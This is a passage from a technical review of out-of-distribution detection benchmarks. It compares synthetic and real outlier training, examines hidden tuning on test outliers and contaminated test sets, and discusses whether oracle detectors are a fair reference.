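| ATOL with DCGAN | CIFAR-10 | 14.3% | 10.8% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| ATOL with BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 8.6% | 10.8% | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| ATOL with DCGAN | CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 39.5% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| ATOL with BigGAN | CIFAR-100 | 36.7% | 39.5% | 91.3% | 90.3% |
| ATOL with BigGAN | ImageNet | 51.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 78.9% |

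VOS performs clearly worse than training on real outliers. Dream-OOD's results are mixed when 100,000 synthetic images are compared with 300,000 real ones. On CIFAR-100, ATOL performs worse than real outliers with the weaker generator and better with the stronger one.

ATOL's largest win, on ImageNet, is less impressive than it looks because training on the real outliers had barely improved the classifier. In the same experiments, the plain softmax score has an FPR95 of 75.2% without any outliers, and Outlier Exposure improved on it by only 1.4 points. ReAct, which also uses no outliers, reaches 58.1%. Zheng and colleagues attribute Outlier Exposure's poor result to an inevitable overlap between real outliers and ImageNet's thousand classes, which is plausible.

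Averages can also hide large differences in both directions. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ATOL with BigGAN has an FPR95 of 55% on house numbers, against 75% for real outliers. On the scenes of Places365, it has 67% against 43%. Two of the six test datasets, LSUN-Resize and iSUN, contain shrunken scene photographs, and LSUN-Resize is the one whose faulty processing left visible noise. ATOL's FPR95 is below 10% on both. Without these two datasets, real outliers have a lower average FPR95 than ATOL on CIFAR-100, 47.9% against 50.7%. On CIFAR-10, ATOL stays ahead, with 12.6% against 15.7%.

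Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, reports the most consistent wins. His method, ASCOOD, calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's output for the correct class. It then changes the picture in the direction that raises this output, by so much that the object becomes unrecognisable while the background stays mostly intact. ASCOOD beats Outlier Exposure on all six benchmarks where he compares the two. VOS again loses to Outlier Exposure on both CIFAR datasets, with AUROCs of 81.4% against 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and 92.0% against 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

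One of the benchmarks has 150 types of car as ID data and 46 other types as outliers. ASCOOD's FPR95 is 40.8%, compared with 60.3% for Outlier Exposure with scene photographs as auxiliary outliers. (Regmi's FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged.) However, ASCOOD also rescales the classifier's features during training. Without the rescaling, its FPR95 is 54.9%, which reduces its advantage from about 20 points to about 5. MixOE, which blends the same scene photographs with ID images, reaches 42.0%, almost as good as ASCOOD. So on this benchmark, the way the detector used its outliers mattered more than whether they were real.

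Neither Doorenbos and colleagues nor Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector on real outliers for comparison. Their experiments still help identify what makes a synthetic outlier effective.

### Variety

A generator can in principle produce anything, including what the makers of a real dataset didn't collect. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of BigGAN's improvement over DCGAN to its more diverse images. BigGAN's images are also better in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity.

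Ilyas and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly. Of their 90 object classes, 20 also occur in the test datasets (11 animals and 9 types of road debris, such as tyres and cardboard). In one run they removed these 20 classes from the training data, and in another they removed 20 classes that occur in none of the test datasets. About 12,850 of the 15,604 outliers remained in each run, so the runs differ only in which objects are missing.

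Because familiar and unfamiliar objects share a picture, they measure average precision instead of AUROC. It is 100% if the detector finds every unfamiliar object, draws accurate boxes and raises no false alarms. For a detector called DINO-DETR, which has a fixed list of classes, they report:

| Classes in training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
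| All 90 | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| Without the 20 that occur in the tests | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Without 20 others | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |

Training on imitations of the test objects adds about one point on RoadObstacle and LostAndFound and almost nothing on RoadAnomaly. The total gain from synthetic outliers is 24 to 37 points, so nearly all of it carries over to objects the detector never saw in training. Even the one-point differences may be partly chance, since repeated runs on LostAndFound typically differ by about that much.

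The same experiment with Grounding DINO as the detector gives larger drops, but they depend little on whether the removed classes appear in the test set. On LostAndFound, average precision falls from 29.2% to 25.6% without the 20 test classes and to 25.1% without the 20 others. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety matters more than which classes are missing. But removing classes also removes about 18% of the outliers, so part of the drop could come from having fewer outliers.

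This is good evidence that synthetic outliers can prepare a detector for unfamiliar objects, but not that they do so better than equally varied real outliers.

### Closeness to the ID data

Another proposed advantage is that a generator can place outliers close to the edge of the ID data, where the detector has to draw its boundary. Real auxiliary outliers may be so different from the ID data that they are easy to reject.

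Du and colleagues compared Dream-OOD with a version in which Stable Diffusion draws objects from 900 other ImageNet classes. Those pictures are varied, but nothing places them near the edge of the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, training on them gave an FPR95 of 49.9%, against 40.3% for Dream-OOD. Increasing the noise in Dream-OOD's third step until the pictures bore little relation to the ID classes also made detection worse. Regmi reversed ASCOOD's change to the pixels, and FPR95 on the car benchmark rose from 40.8% to 60.2%. The reversed change also destroys the object, but the classifier already has low confidence on the resulting picture and learns less from it.

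Doorenbos and colleagues varied how far NCIS's synthetic outliers were from the training data. Detection improved as the outliers got closer, but started to get worse once they became too similar to the ID data.

Placing synthetic outliers close to the edge in a network's feature space also doesn't guarantee good results on near-OOD data. On the car benchmark, VOS has an FPR95 of 63.2%, and NPOS, a related method that doesn't assume Gaussian features, has 89.1%. Both do worse than the plain softmax score, which uses no outlier training and has 58.2%. Outlier Exposure also does worse, with 60.3%, so real outliers don't help either if they are equally unsuited to the task. VOS does better on a benchmark of aircraft types, where its FPR95 is 57.3%, compared with 63.8% for the softmax score.

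ATOL with DCGAN, as usual, detects far-OOD data better than near-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its FPR95 averages 14.3% on the six standard OOD datasets but is 42.8% on CIFAR-100. KNN, which uses no outliers, still does worse on CIFAR-100, at 49.2%. In text experiments by Abbas and colleagues, synthetic outliers also closed a much smaller share of the gap to the oracle on the near-OOD BeaverTails sets than on distant topics.

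### Quantity

A generator can make unlimited outliers, and training on more of them improves detection. ATOL makes new outliers at every training step, four for each ID image, or about two million over ten passes through CIFAR's 50,000 training images. When Zheng and colleagues used one outlier per ID image instead of four, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 55.0% to 63.3%. Doorenbos and colleagues found that detection improves with the number of outliers roughly as a power law, so each further improvement takes many more outliers than the last.

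Ilyas and colleagues gained little from using more than a quarter of their edited scenes. With a quarter of them, and the original pictures in place of the rest, average precision on RoadObstacle was 46.4%, compared with 48.7% for the full set. On RoadAnomaly there was no difference. Detection of ordinary objects such as cars and pedestrians fell by 0.4 points with the smaller set, compared with 1.7 points with the full set.

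Quantity can't explain every case where synthetic outliers beat real ones, since Dream-OOD achieved a lower FPR95 with a third as many images as the real outlier set it was compared with. Quantity matters most where real examples are scarce, as they are for the oracle trained on 374 programming tasks.

### Outliers that contain ID objects

Any large collection of real images may include some that belong to an ID class, and training on them as outliers teaches the detector to reject ID inputs. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect by mixing CIFAR-100 images into the real outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. FPR95 rose from 35.7% with no ID images to 64.2% when ID images made up three quarters of the outliers.

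Generators have this problem too, although they are meant to avoid it. They usually learn from the ID data or receive its class names, so they produce ID objects most easily. When Du and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two ID classes to get something in between, they mostly got ordinary members of one of the classes. In the street scenes, Stable Diffusion was supposed to replace 9,952 cars with unusual objects, but it painted another car in 1,307 cases (13%). The detector's average precision on ordinary cars is 51.0% if these cars keep their outlier label, and 54.7% if the original pictures and labels are restored.

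Missing labels cause even more trouble in street scenes, because an object detector learns to treat anything without a label as background. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 test classes from the pictures, DINO-DETR's average precision on RoadAnomaly fell by only 0.2 points, but it fell from 26.0% to 20.0% when they left the objects in and removed only the labels. The accuracy of the boxes matters most. Correcting the original boxes, which outlined the replaced object instead of the new one, raised average precision on RoadObstacle from 1.3% to 46.9%.

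ATOL's safeguard also matters a lot. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 is 55% with all its parts, 74% if the classifier doesn't learn to match the artificial ID images to the real ones, and 93% if the two regions of the generator's input space may overlap. A careful method can therefore make good use of unreliable outliers, but synthetic outliers don't automatically have cleaner labels. Whether they are cleaner than a given real dataset depends on how well someone checked both sets.

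### Traces of the generator

Generated images can carry technical traces, just as real datasets can. Stable Diffusion's images must be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels for training with CIFAR. Doorenbos and colleagues found that the shrinking method had a surprisingly large effect on detection, which got much worse when the synthetic outliers and the test images had been shrunk by different methods. They conclude that the detectors rely more on low-level statistics than on what an image shows.

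Their experiments give a rough estimate of how much this matters. They started with a version close to Dream-OOD, using 6,400 synthetic outliers, CIFAR-100 as ID data and nearest-neighbour resizing. Its average FPR95 was 48.8%. Switching to bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring pixels, lowered this to 33.5%. The new ways of finding and sampling embeddings then lowered it to 18.6%, and choosing randomly between the two resizing methods during training finally lowered it to 12.8%. Resizing accounted for about 21 points of the 36-point improvement, and better outliers for about 15.

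Dream-OOD's results on CIFAR-100 also look suspicious. Its FPR95 is 1.1% on iSUN and 70.9% on Places365. Both datasets consist of scene photographs, so their content can hardly explain a 70-point difference. The detector is probably responding to how the iSUN images were processed, and the low iSUN figure greatly reduces the average FPR95 on which Dream-OOD beat real outliers.

With its full set of outliers, NCIS lowers the average FPR95 on the same five datasets to 10.8%, while Du and colleagues got 54.3% from 300,000 real images with the same type of network. The two results aren't directly comparable, because NCIS trained for 250 passes through the data instead of 100, and the real images weren't randomly resized. Resizing alone made a large difference to the synthetic outliers, so the real ones would need the same treatment before anyone could say which are better.

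## Outlier data used by methods said to need none

In most comparisons, a detector counts as outlier-free if it was not trained on outliers. However, its developers may have used outliers to choose its settings, and the underlying network may have been pretrained on images of the "unknown" classes. Some of the test outliers may also not be outliers. Each of these problems changes the performance gap between an oracle and the other detectors.

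### Settings chosen on outliers

Two detectors from 2018 used outliers to choose their settings. ODIN used them to set its temperature and input perturbation, and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector used them to set its layer weights. Lee and Kang point out that the Mahalanobis detector has a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset. Its scores on house numbers and on scenes therefore come from detectors with different weights.

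Zhang and colleagues list both methods among those whose settings came from the test samples, which is oracle tuning. They object that this breaks a basic rule of machine learning and makes results look too good.

Their benchmark chooses the settings using other outliers, and neither method does well. On CIFAR-10, ODIN has an AUROC of 82.9% on near-OOD data and 88.0% on far-OOD data. The plain softmax score, which ODIN was meant to improve, reaches 88.0% and 90.7%. On near-OOD data, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector gets 60.4% with CIFAR-10 and 46.3%, worse than guessing, with CIFAR-100. The benchmark doesn't include versions tuned on the test outliers, so we can't tell from these figures how much the original tuning helped.

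A method can also use outliers to choose when to stop training. OpenGAN trains one network to produce fake features and a second to tell them from real ones, and uses the second network's output as the detection score. Kong and Ramanan, who proposed OpenGAN, used real outliers to decide which version of the second network to keep. With separate validation outliers, OpenGAN averages about 54% on both near-OOD and far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. On far-OOD data, its results across three training runs have a standard deviation of more than 15 points. When results vary that much, picking the version that does best on the test outliers can make a large difference, even though no outlier enters the training loss.

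Hsu and colleagues (2020) designed Generalized ODIN to remove the need for outliers. It splits each of the classifier's outputs into a dividend and a divisor and learns both from ID data, so the learned divisor replaces the temperature that ODIN's users had to choose. Lee and Kang count it among the methods that no longer depend on OOD data, but Zhang and colleagues list it among methods tuned on test samples. Both groups agree that it trains without outliers.

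The best value of even a single constant can depend on the outliers used to choose it. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that the best clipping percentile for ReAct differs between OOD datasets. In one comparison they therefore averaged ReAct's and ODIN's results over five settings instead of reporting the best result, and both methods were less stable than the energy score, which has no such constant.

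A formula without constants can still contain a choice. Lee and Kang's VarRatio divides a distance by a variance, but it could have used the square root of the variance or its square. To check how much this mattered, they tuned the exponent and one other constant on the test sets. For their 11 ImageNet networks, the best values raised the average AUROC by only 0.5 points, so hidden tuning can't explain much of VarRatio's score.

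### What OpenOOD keeps apart

Many recent papers use the validation outliers that come with OpenOOD v1.5. These are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for the two CIFAR benchmarks, and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet benchmarks. The papers try various values for a detector's adjustable constants and use those with the best AUROC on the validation data in the final test. Zhang and colleagues also use the validation data to choose the best checkpoint during training. Methods listed under "without outlier data" can therefore depend on a thousand or more real outliers.

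The validation and test outliers share no images or categories, but some come from the same source. Each CIFAR benchmark takes validation outliers from Tiny ImageNet and uses the rest of Tiny ImageNet as one of its six test datasets. The ImageNet benchmark takes validation outliers from OpenImage-O and uses the rest as one of its five. For those two datasets, the tuning resembles an oracle's, because the detector's constants may suit the way the pictures were collected and resized.

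The overlap has more weight in the group averages that papers usually report. Tiny ImageNet makes up half of the near-OOD average for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O makes up a third of the far-OOD average for ImageNet. Lee and Kang tuned a single constant this way with no measurable harm, but newer detectors have more constants.

### Tuning without given outliers

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different outlier datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. A detector's FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. Researchers could therefore make their method look better than a rival's just by choosing different validation outliers.

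Some researchers avoid real outliers by tuning on images of random noise, but the resulting detector can perform badly. With ImageNet as ID data and a ResNet-50 network, a KNN detector tuned on noise has an AUROC of 63.8% on the plant pictures of iNaturalist. If the tuning outliers are instead ID pictures with small changes designed to mislead the classifier, the AUROC is 86.4%. The two detectors differ only in the number of neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the choice of tuning outliers hardly affects KNN.

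Mondal and colleagues propose using some of the ID classes as stand-ins for outliers:

1. Remove a few classes at random from the training data and train a new classifier on the rest.
2. Repeat this with other random choices, which gives a collection of classifiers that have each missed different classes.
3. Search for the detector constants that best separate the missing classes from the remaining ones, on average over all these classifiers.
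4. Use those constants with the original classifier, which knows every class.

Mondal and colleagues also have to choose how many classes to leave out. Too few represent only a narrow range of outliers, while too many make the new classifiers unlike the original. For CIFAR-100, they try eight values from 5 to 40 classes, with ten random selections each, so the procedure trains 80 extra classifiers. They keep the number that gives the best result on fresh samples of the stand-in task, which isn't always the best number for real outliers. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, removing 30 classes instead of the selected number would have improved three of the five detectors by about 0.9 points.

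Of the five detectors, ReAct, KNN and ASH have one constant each. ASH removes most of a network's activations and rescales the rest. VRA has three constants, which determine how it treats small, medium and large activations. PLF reshapes the activations with a more general function that has seven. The table shows how each detector's AUROC changes, in points, when the stand-in classes replace OpenOOD's validation outliers. Each figure is an average over two ID datasets, either CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 or the 200-class and full versions of ImageNet.

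| Detector (constants) | CIFAR, near-OOD | CIFAR, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| ASH (1) | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| KNN (1) | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| VRA (3) | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| PLF (7) | −1.4 | −1.1 | +0.9 | −3.3 |

Mondal and colleagues call the results generally comparable, which is fair for the detectors with one constant, whose average change is close to zero. VRA and PLF, which have more to adjust, lose 1.2 points on average, so real outliers helped them more.

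On ImageNet, all five detectors do worse without the OpenOOD outliers on far-OOD data, the group that includes the outliers' source, OpenImage-O. On CIFAR, where the source belongs to the near-OOD group, VRA and PLF lose more on near-OOD data. The detectors may have benefited from tuning on a source that also appears in the test data. The ImageNet losses could also occur because missing classes from the same dataset are near-OOD by nature and may be poor preparation for far-OOD data. Scores for each test dataset under both kinds of tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

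Of the ways to tune without real outliers, the stand-in classes work best for detectors with several constants to tune. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, they beat both random noise and misleading ID pictures in 10 of 12 tests each for VRA and PLF. On the full ImageNet with ResNet-50, they do best in three of five tests for PLF. For detectors with one constant, the best method varies.

Lee and Kang tried the same idea on CIFAR-100 to choose the multiplier in their distance score. The result fell short of VarRatio, and the chosen multiplier varied about tenfold depending on which classes were missing. Averaging over many selections, as Mondal and colleagues do, should reduce this variation, but it requires training more classifiers. The method can tune constants without outliers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will suit outliers very different from the ID classes.

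### Auxiliary outliers close to the test outliers

Outlier Exposure openly trains on outliers, but it is said not to need them from the target dataset. Its results on small images seem to support this. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and 300,000 random web images as auxiliary outliers, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 98.6% over six OOD datasets, up from 93.4% with ordinary training.

They suspected that the web images resembled the test outliers more than the word "auxiliary" suggests, so they measured the distance between the two sets. A network turns every picture into a list of features, which is rescaled to length 1. For each test outlier, they find the K most similar auxiliary pictures and average the distances to them. The average over all N test outliers is the distance between the datasets:

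distance = (1 / NK) × Σᵢ Σₖ d(zᵢ, aᵢₖ)

Here zᵢ is the feature list of the i-th test outlier, aᵢₖ is that of its k-th nearest auxiliary picture, and d is the distance between them. An oracle's training outliers would normally be very close to the test outliers by this measure, because both come from the same dataset.

The detectors trained with Outlier Exposure did worse as this distance grew, on both small and large benchmarks. A second measure, which compares the two sets of features as whole distributions instead of picture by picture, gave the same result. Wang and colleagues also searched the combined ID and auxiliary training pictures for the nearest neighbours of individual test outliers. The neighbours of scenes and textures in the CIFAR-10 test came from the auxiliary pictures, but on the large benchmarks the neighbours often did not.

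Using more training images didn't make up for their distance from the real outliers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 300,000 web images with YFCC15M, a much larger collection of web photographs, Outlier Exposure did no better on CIFAR-10.

On larger images, it often did worse than ordinary training. The AUROCs below are for ImageNet and three specialised collections of birds, cars and aircraft, where the outliers are classes missing from training. Each figure is the average for an easy and a hard set of outliers, and all three versions use the classifier's largest raw output as their score.

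| ID data | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure with scenes | Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Birds | 83.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| Cars | 88.1% | 84.9% | 77.7% |
| Aircraft | 86.6% | 83.8% | 70.4% |

Training with scene photographs as outliers improves results slightly on ImageNet but lowers them by seven points on birds. An unfamiliar bird looks much more like the familiar birds than like a photograph of a kitchen or a beach, so learning to reject scenes prepares a model poorly for rejecting unfamiliar birds. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of Outlier Exposure's strength on the usual benchmarks comes from overlap between its auxiliary outliers and the test outliers. They add that suitable auxiliary data are hard to find for large benchmarks.

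The evidence is a correlation over a limited number of datasets, and besides distance, the large benchmarks differ from CIFAR in having bigger images and classes that are often harder to tell apart. But Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different data. They find that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers, as ImageNet pictures resemble those in Tiny ImageNet.

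Two outlier datasets that share no object classes may therefore still not be independent. Shared classes do not always matter either. When Ilyas and colleagues removed imitations of the test objects, one street-scene detector lost about a point at most. Similarity in the kind of picture may matter more than shared object classes.

### Classes seen in pretraining

Many detectors now start from a network pretrained on a huge collection of images. Their developers add no outliers of their own, but the collection may already contain many images of the classes they later treat as unknown.

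For example, the 980 classes in SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset for ImageNet, come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that also contains the usual thousand classes. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet-21K. A network pretrained this way has learned from labelled pictures of the "unknown" classes, and possibly from some of the test pictures too. Fine-tuning it on the thousand ID classes doesn't necessarily erase what it learned about the others.

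We may not know exactly which classes were in the data of a model trained on web images and their captions, but we can test what it recognises. The "Ground Truth" row of *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models* reports one such test. An image-text model given the true names of the outlier classes mistook only 0.12% of the scenes in Places for ID images. It had no training pictures from Places, so it must have learned what such scenes look like in pretraining. The scenes were out-of-distribution for that model only in the sense that they weren't on the list of ID classes.

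Pretraining usually helps detection. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with two pretrained models of the same basic architecture. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, was much better on far-OOD data but not clearly better on near-OOD data. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, was better in every comparison after they added a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) also found, in *In or Out?*, that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps, but that the type of pretraining matters a lot.

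The gains from pretraining may come partly from exposure to the unknown classes and partly from training on more images, which can improve a network's features even for classes absent from the pretraining data. The two effects are hard to separate unless some of the test classes are known to be absent from that data. Without such a check, a small gap between a pretrained detector and an oracle doesn't prove that outlier information is unnecessary, because the pretraining may have supplied it.

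### ID objects among the test outliers

A test dataset for ImageNet should contain no object from any of ImageNet's thousand classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each of the common ones by eye and left out unclear cases. These are the shares that did contain such an object:

| Outlier dataset | Pictures with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
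| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some errors follow from the class names. Places has a class for hayfields, for example, and hay is an ImageNet class. Others are visible only in the pictures. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and a picture labelled "striped" may show a zebra. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an ID object even in the background, a strict rule but one the benchmarks depend on.

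These errors penalise better classifiers more. In one example, a strong network recognises a pole beside a desert road and accepts the picture as ID, which the test counts as a mistake. A weaker network misses the pole and flags the picture because its confidence is low, which the test counts as a success.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images containing ID objects from Species, the FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax score and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had inflated the error rates and hidden part of the difference between the two methods. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the images counted as mistakes contained an ID object.

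A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a share c of the test outliers look just like ID inputs to the detector. It ranks those no better than chance, so its measured scores are

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c × 50%

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × true FPR95 + c × 95%

In SSB-hard, where 41.6% of the supposed outliers were found to be in-distribution, a detector that is perfect on genuine outliers gets an AUROC of 79% and an FPR95 of 40%. A detector with an AUROC of 95% on genuine outliers gets 76%. A ten-point difference in AUROC between two detectors shrinks to about six points.

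An oracle can learn to reject these pictures because it trains on others from the same dataset, all labelled as outliers. It can learn, for example, that a rainbow lorikeet is an outlier, even though lorikeets are an ImageNet class. Lee and Kang's results suggest that oracles do learn this. Their linear fit on all features, trained on the target dataset, averages 98.91% over the five ImageNet test datasets, so it must average at least 94.5% on SSB-hard, even if it is perfect on the other four. That is far above the 79% limit for a detector that accepts ID objects wherever they appear, so the oracle must be rejecting many pictures it should accept.

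On such a dataset, other methods are penalised for correctly recognising ID objects, while the oracle scores higher by learning the wrong labels. Part of the gap between them therefore measures errors in the dataset, and a method that closed this part would be getting worse at OOD detection. If the contaminated images can't be told apart from ID data at all, the errors lower the Bayes ceiling and therefore the oracle's score too.

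To avoid these problems, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each one for ID objects. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO as a near-OOD dataset for ImageNet, but its other near-OOD dataset is SSB-hard, and Textures is still a far-OOD dataset. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the ID classes. Lee and Kang used the original Tiny ImageNet validation set, so some of the outliers in their CIFAR-100 tests may also have been mislabelled.

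## Is the oracle a fair reference, and how should the comparison be run?

Hidden tuning and mislabelled outliers distort the gap between an oracle and other detectors, but careful researchers can correct for both. It is less obvious what the gap would mean in a clean comparison. The usual case for the oracle has three steps:

1. The oracle separates the target outliers from the ID data, so it is possible to separate them.
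2. The oracle uses the same model and the same ID data as the method under test.
3. The gap between the two scores is therefore the cost of not training on the target outliers.

The two versions of Abbas and colleagues' toxicity classifier come close to meeting these conditions, so we can reasonably say that training on imitations instead of real ToxiGen statements raised FPR95 by about eight points. Many other comparisons fail to meet at least one of the conditions.

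### Objections and replies

An oracle may fall short of the Bayes ceiling. The first step still works, because a high score shows that a detector can separate the datasets at least that well. But researchers go wrong when they treat a low score as proof that no detector can separate them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, train a linear oracle on the features of ImageNet classifiers. They call 100% minus its AUROC an irreducible error for every method that uses those features. This error stays above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD dataset, even with the largest network they tried.

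A linear oracle can miss outliers that a curved boundary would catch, as the one in the plane did. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet experiments, a small network trained as an oracle beat the linear version by only 0.2 points, so the linear bound may not be far off. But that bound applies only to detectors that use the same network's features. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlap almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 54%. People can easily tell the pictures apart, so an oracle that retrained the whole network should do far better.

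An oracle may also separate two datasets by traces of resizing or by each dataset's characteristic style. An ideal detector could arguably use these differences too, so the oracle may still be a valid upper bound, but its lead over other detectors becomes a weaker measure of how much useful improvement is possible. If an oracle gains ten points from compression marks, another detector has to detect compression marks to close the gap, which has no practical use. Putting all images through the same processing removes some of these cues, and testing on a held-out dataset can expose others.

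The second step is harder than it sounds because oracles and their rivals often differ in more than their training outliers. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compares a linear oracle with several detectors that use only ID data. With film reviews as ID data and news articles as outliers, the oracle has an AUROC of 91.8%, below the Mahalanobis distance's 94.0%. The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's own features, while the oracle uses a list of numbers describing how those features shift when noise disturbs the network. This list evidently leaves out some useful information. When Balachandran switches off parts of the network instead of adding noise, the oracle reaches 97.2% on the same two datasets.

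The training recipe also affects detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training. Detection improved as classification accuracy rose, then declined for the advanced recipes that pushed accuracy highest. No detector was best for all recipes. Retraining the network with a different recipe can therefore raise or lower the oracle's score for reasons unrelated to the outliers.

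If the rival method had hidden access to outliers, its gap to the oracle may understate how much performance is lost without them. The size of the error is hard to guess because Mondal and colleagues found in their tuning experiments that such access doesn't always help. Disclosing the access solves most of this problem, and there is no need to drop the oracle.

Finally, one target dataset can't represent everything that a deployed system will meet. A defender of the oracle can accept this, since the comparison is only meant to measure the loss in performance on that target. But the result may not carry over, even to another use of the same detector. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors, based on models that compare images with class names, on 17 ID datasets. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one of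 them.

The ranking of the detectors changed too. When the ID data are photographs of 200 bird species, a detector that measures how strongly an image matches its best class name has an FPR95 of 2%, while one that measures how much stronger that match is than the others has an FPR95 of 23%. On ImageNet, the second criterion is better.

### Diagnosis, ranking and forecast

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. An oracle is most useful for finding out why another detector fails. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the outliers, and got an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. A linear oracle separated the memos perfectly, so the information needed to detect them was there. It turned out that the model had trained on memos and the detector's ID examples included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained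 the model, the same detector reached 91.1%.

When the outliers were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors trained without outliers scored between 51% and 60%, and even the oracle reached only 88%. The class was hard to detect, and nothing had leaked into the ID data.

Balachandran turned this contrast into a rule that flags a possible leak when the oracle reaches 95% but the best detector without outliers stays below 65%. In a test of 52 settings, the rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and 1 of 32 clean settings. The false alarm was CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers, which is a hard pair. A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the detector's ID examples and refit the detector, without retraining the network. In the 20 leaks, this raised the best AUROC from 25–78% to 81–100%.

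Ranking other methods against the oracle is unfair, because it trained on data they didn't have. Listing the oracle's score doesn't change the order of the other methods, but converting their scores into shares of the gap closed between the floor and the oracle can. Suppose the floor and the oracle have an FPR95 of 80% and 0% on one dataset, and 12% and 2% on another. Method A gets 40% and 12%, and method B gets 64% and 6%. A has the better average FPR95, 26% against 35%. But A closes 50% and 0% of the gap, which averages 25%, and B closes 20% and 60%, which averages 40%. A ranking should therefore use the plain scores and compare methods with equal access to outliers.

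The oracle's score is a fair forecast of deployed performance only if future outliers come from the same source as the training outliers. That may hold for a factory camera that keeps recording the same kind of faulty part, but it doesn't hold for a comment filter that has to handle anything people paste into it. The score on held-out datasets is a better guide there.

### The precedent from domain generalisation

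Researchers in the neighbouring field of domain generalisation have had a similar debate. They train a classifier on several kinds of data, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on another kind, such as sketches. The classifier should name the objects in the sketches, whereas an OOD detector might flag the sketches as outliers.

In domain generalization, researchers have to choose their training settings without data from the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) criticizes some papers for not explaining how they chose theirs, since they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing settings on test-domain data "oracle selection", and they don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark. They ask researchers who use it to label the results clearly and to state how they limited access to the test domain.

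One of their reasons is that comparing an oracle-selected method with an ordinary baseline is invalid. Their own results on Colored MNIST illustrate this. It consists of digits whose colour hints at the label in a way that changes between domains. The table shows accuracy for plain training on all the training domains and for IRM, a method that looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain:

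| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 57.8% | 67.7% |

IRM leads plain training by half a point or by ten points in a like-for-like comparison. Comparing IRM's oracle result with plain training's ordinary result would give a lead of 16 points.

Their other reason is that unlimited access makes the results meaningless, because one could simply train on the test domain. They therefore gave each algorithm 20 random choices of settings and evaluated only the final version of each network, so nobody could choose when to stop training based on test accuracy. Oracle results can still be too high because of access to the test domain, or too low because 20 attempts may miss the best settings. Oracle selection raised the average accuracy of plain training across seven datasets from 66.6% to 68.7%. Gulrajani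 and Lopez-Paz take the difference as a sign that researchers could find better ways to choose settings, which is a diagnosis in the sense above.

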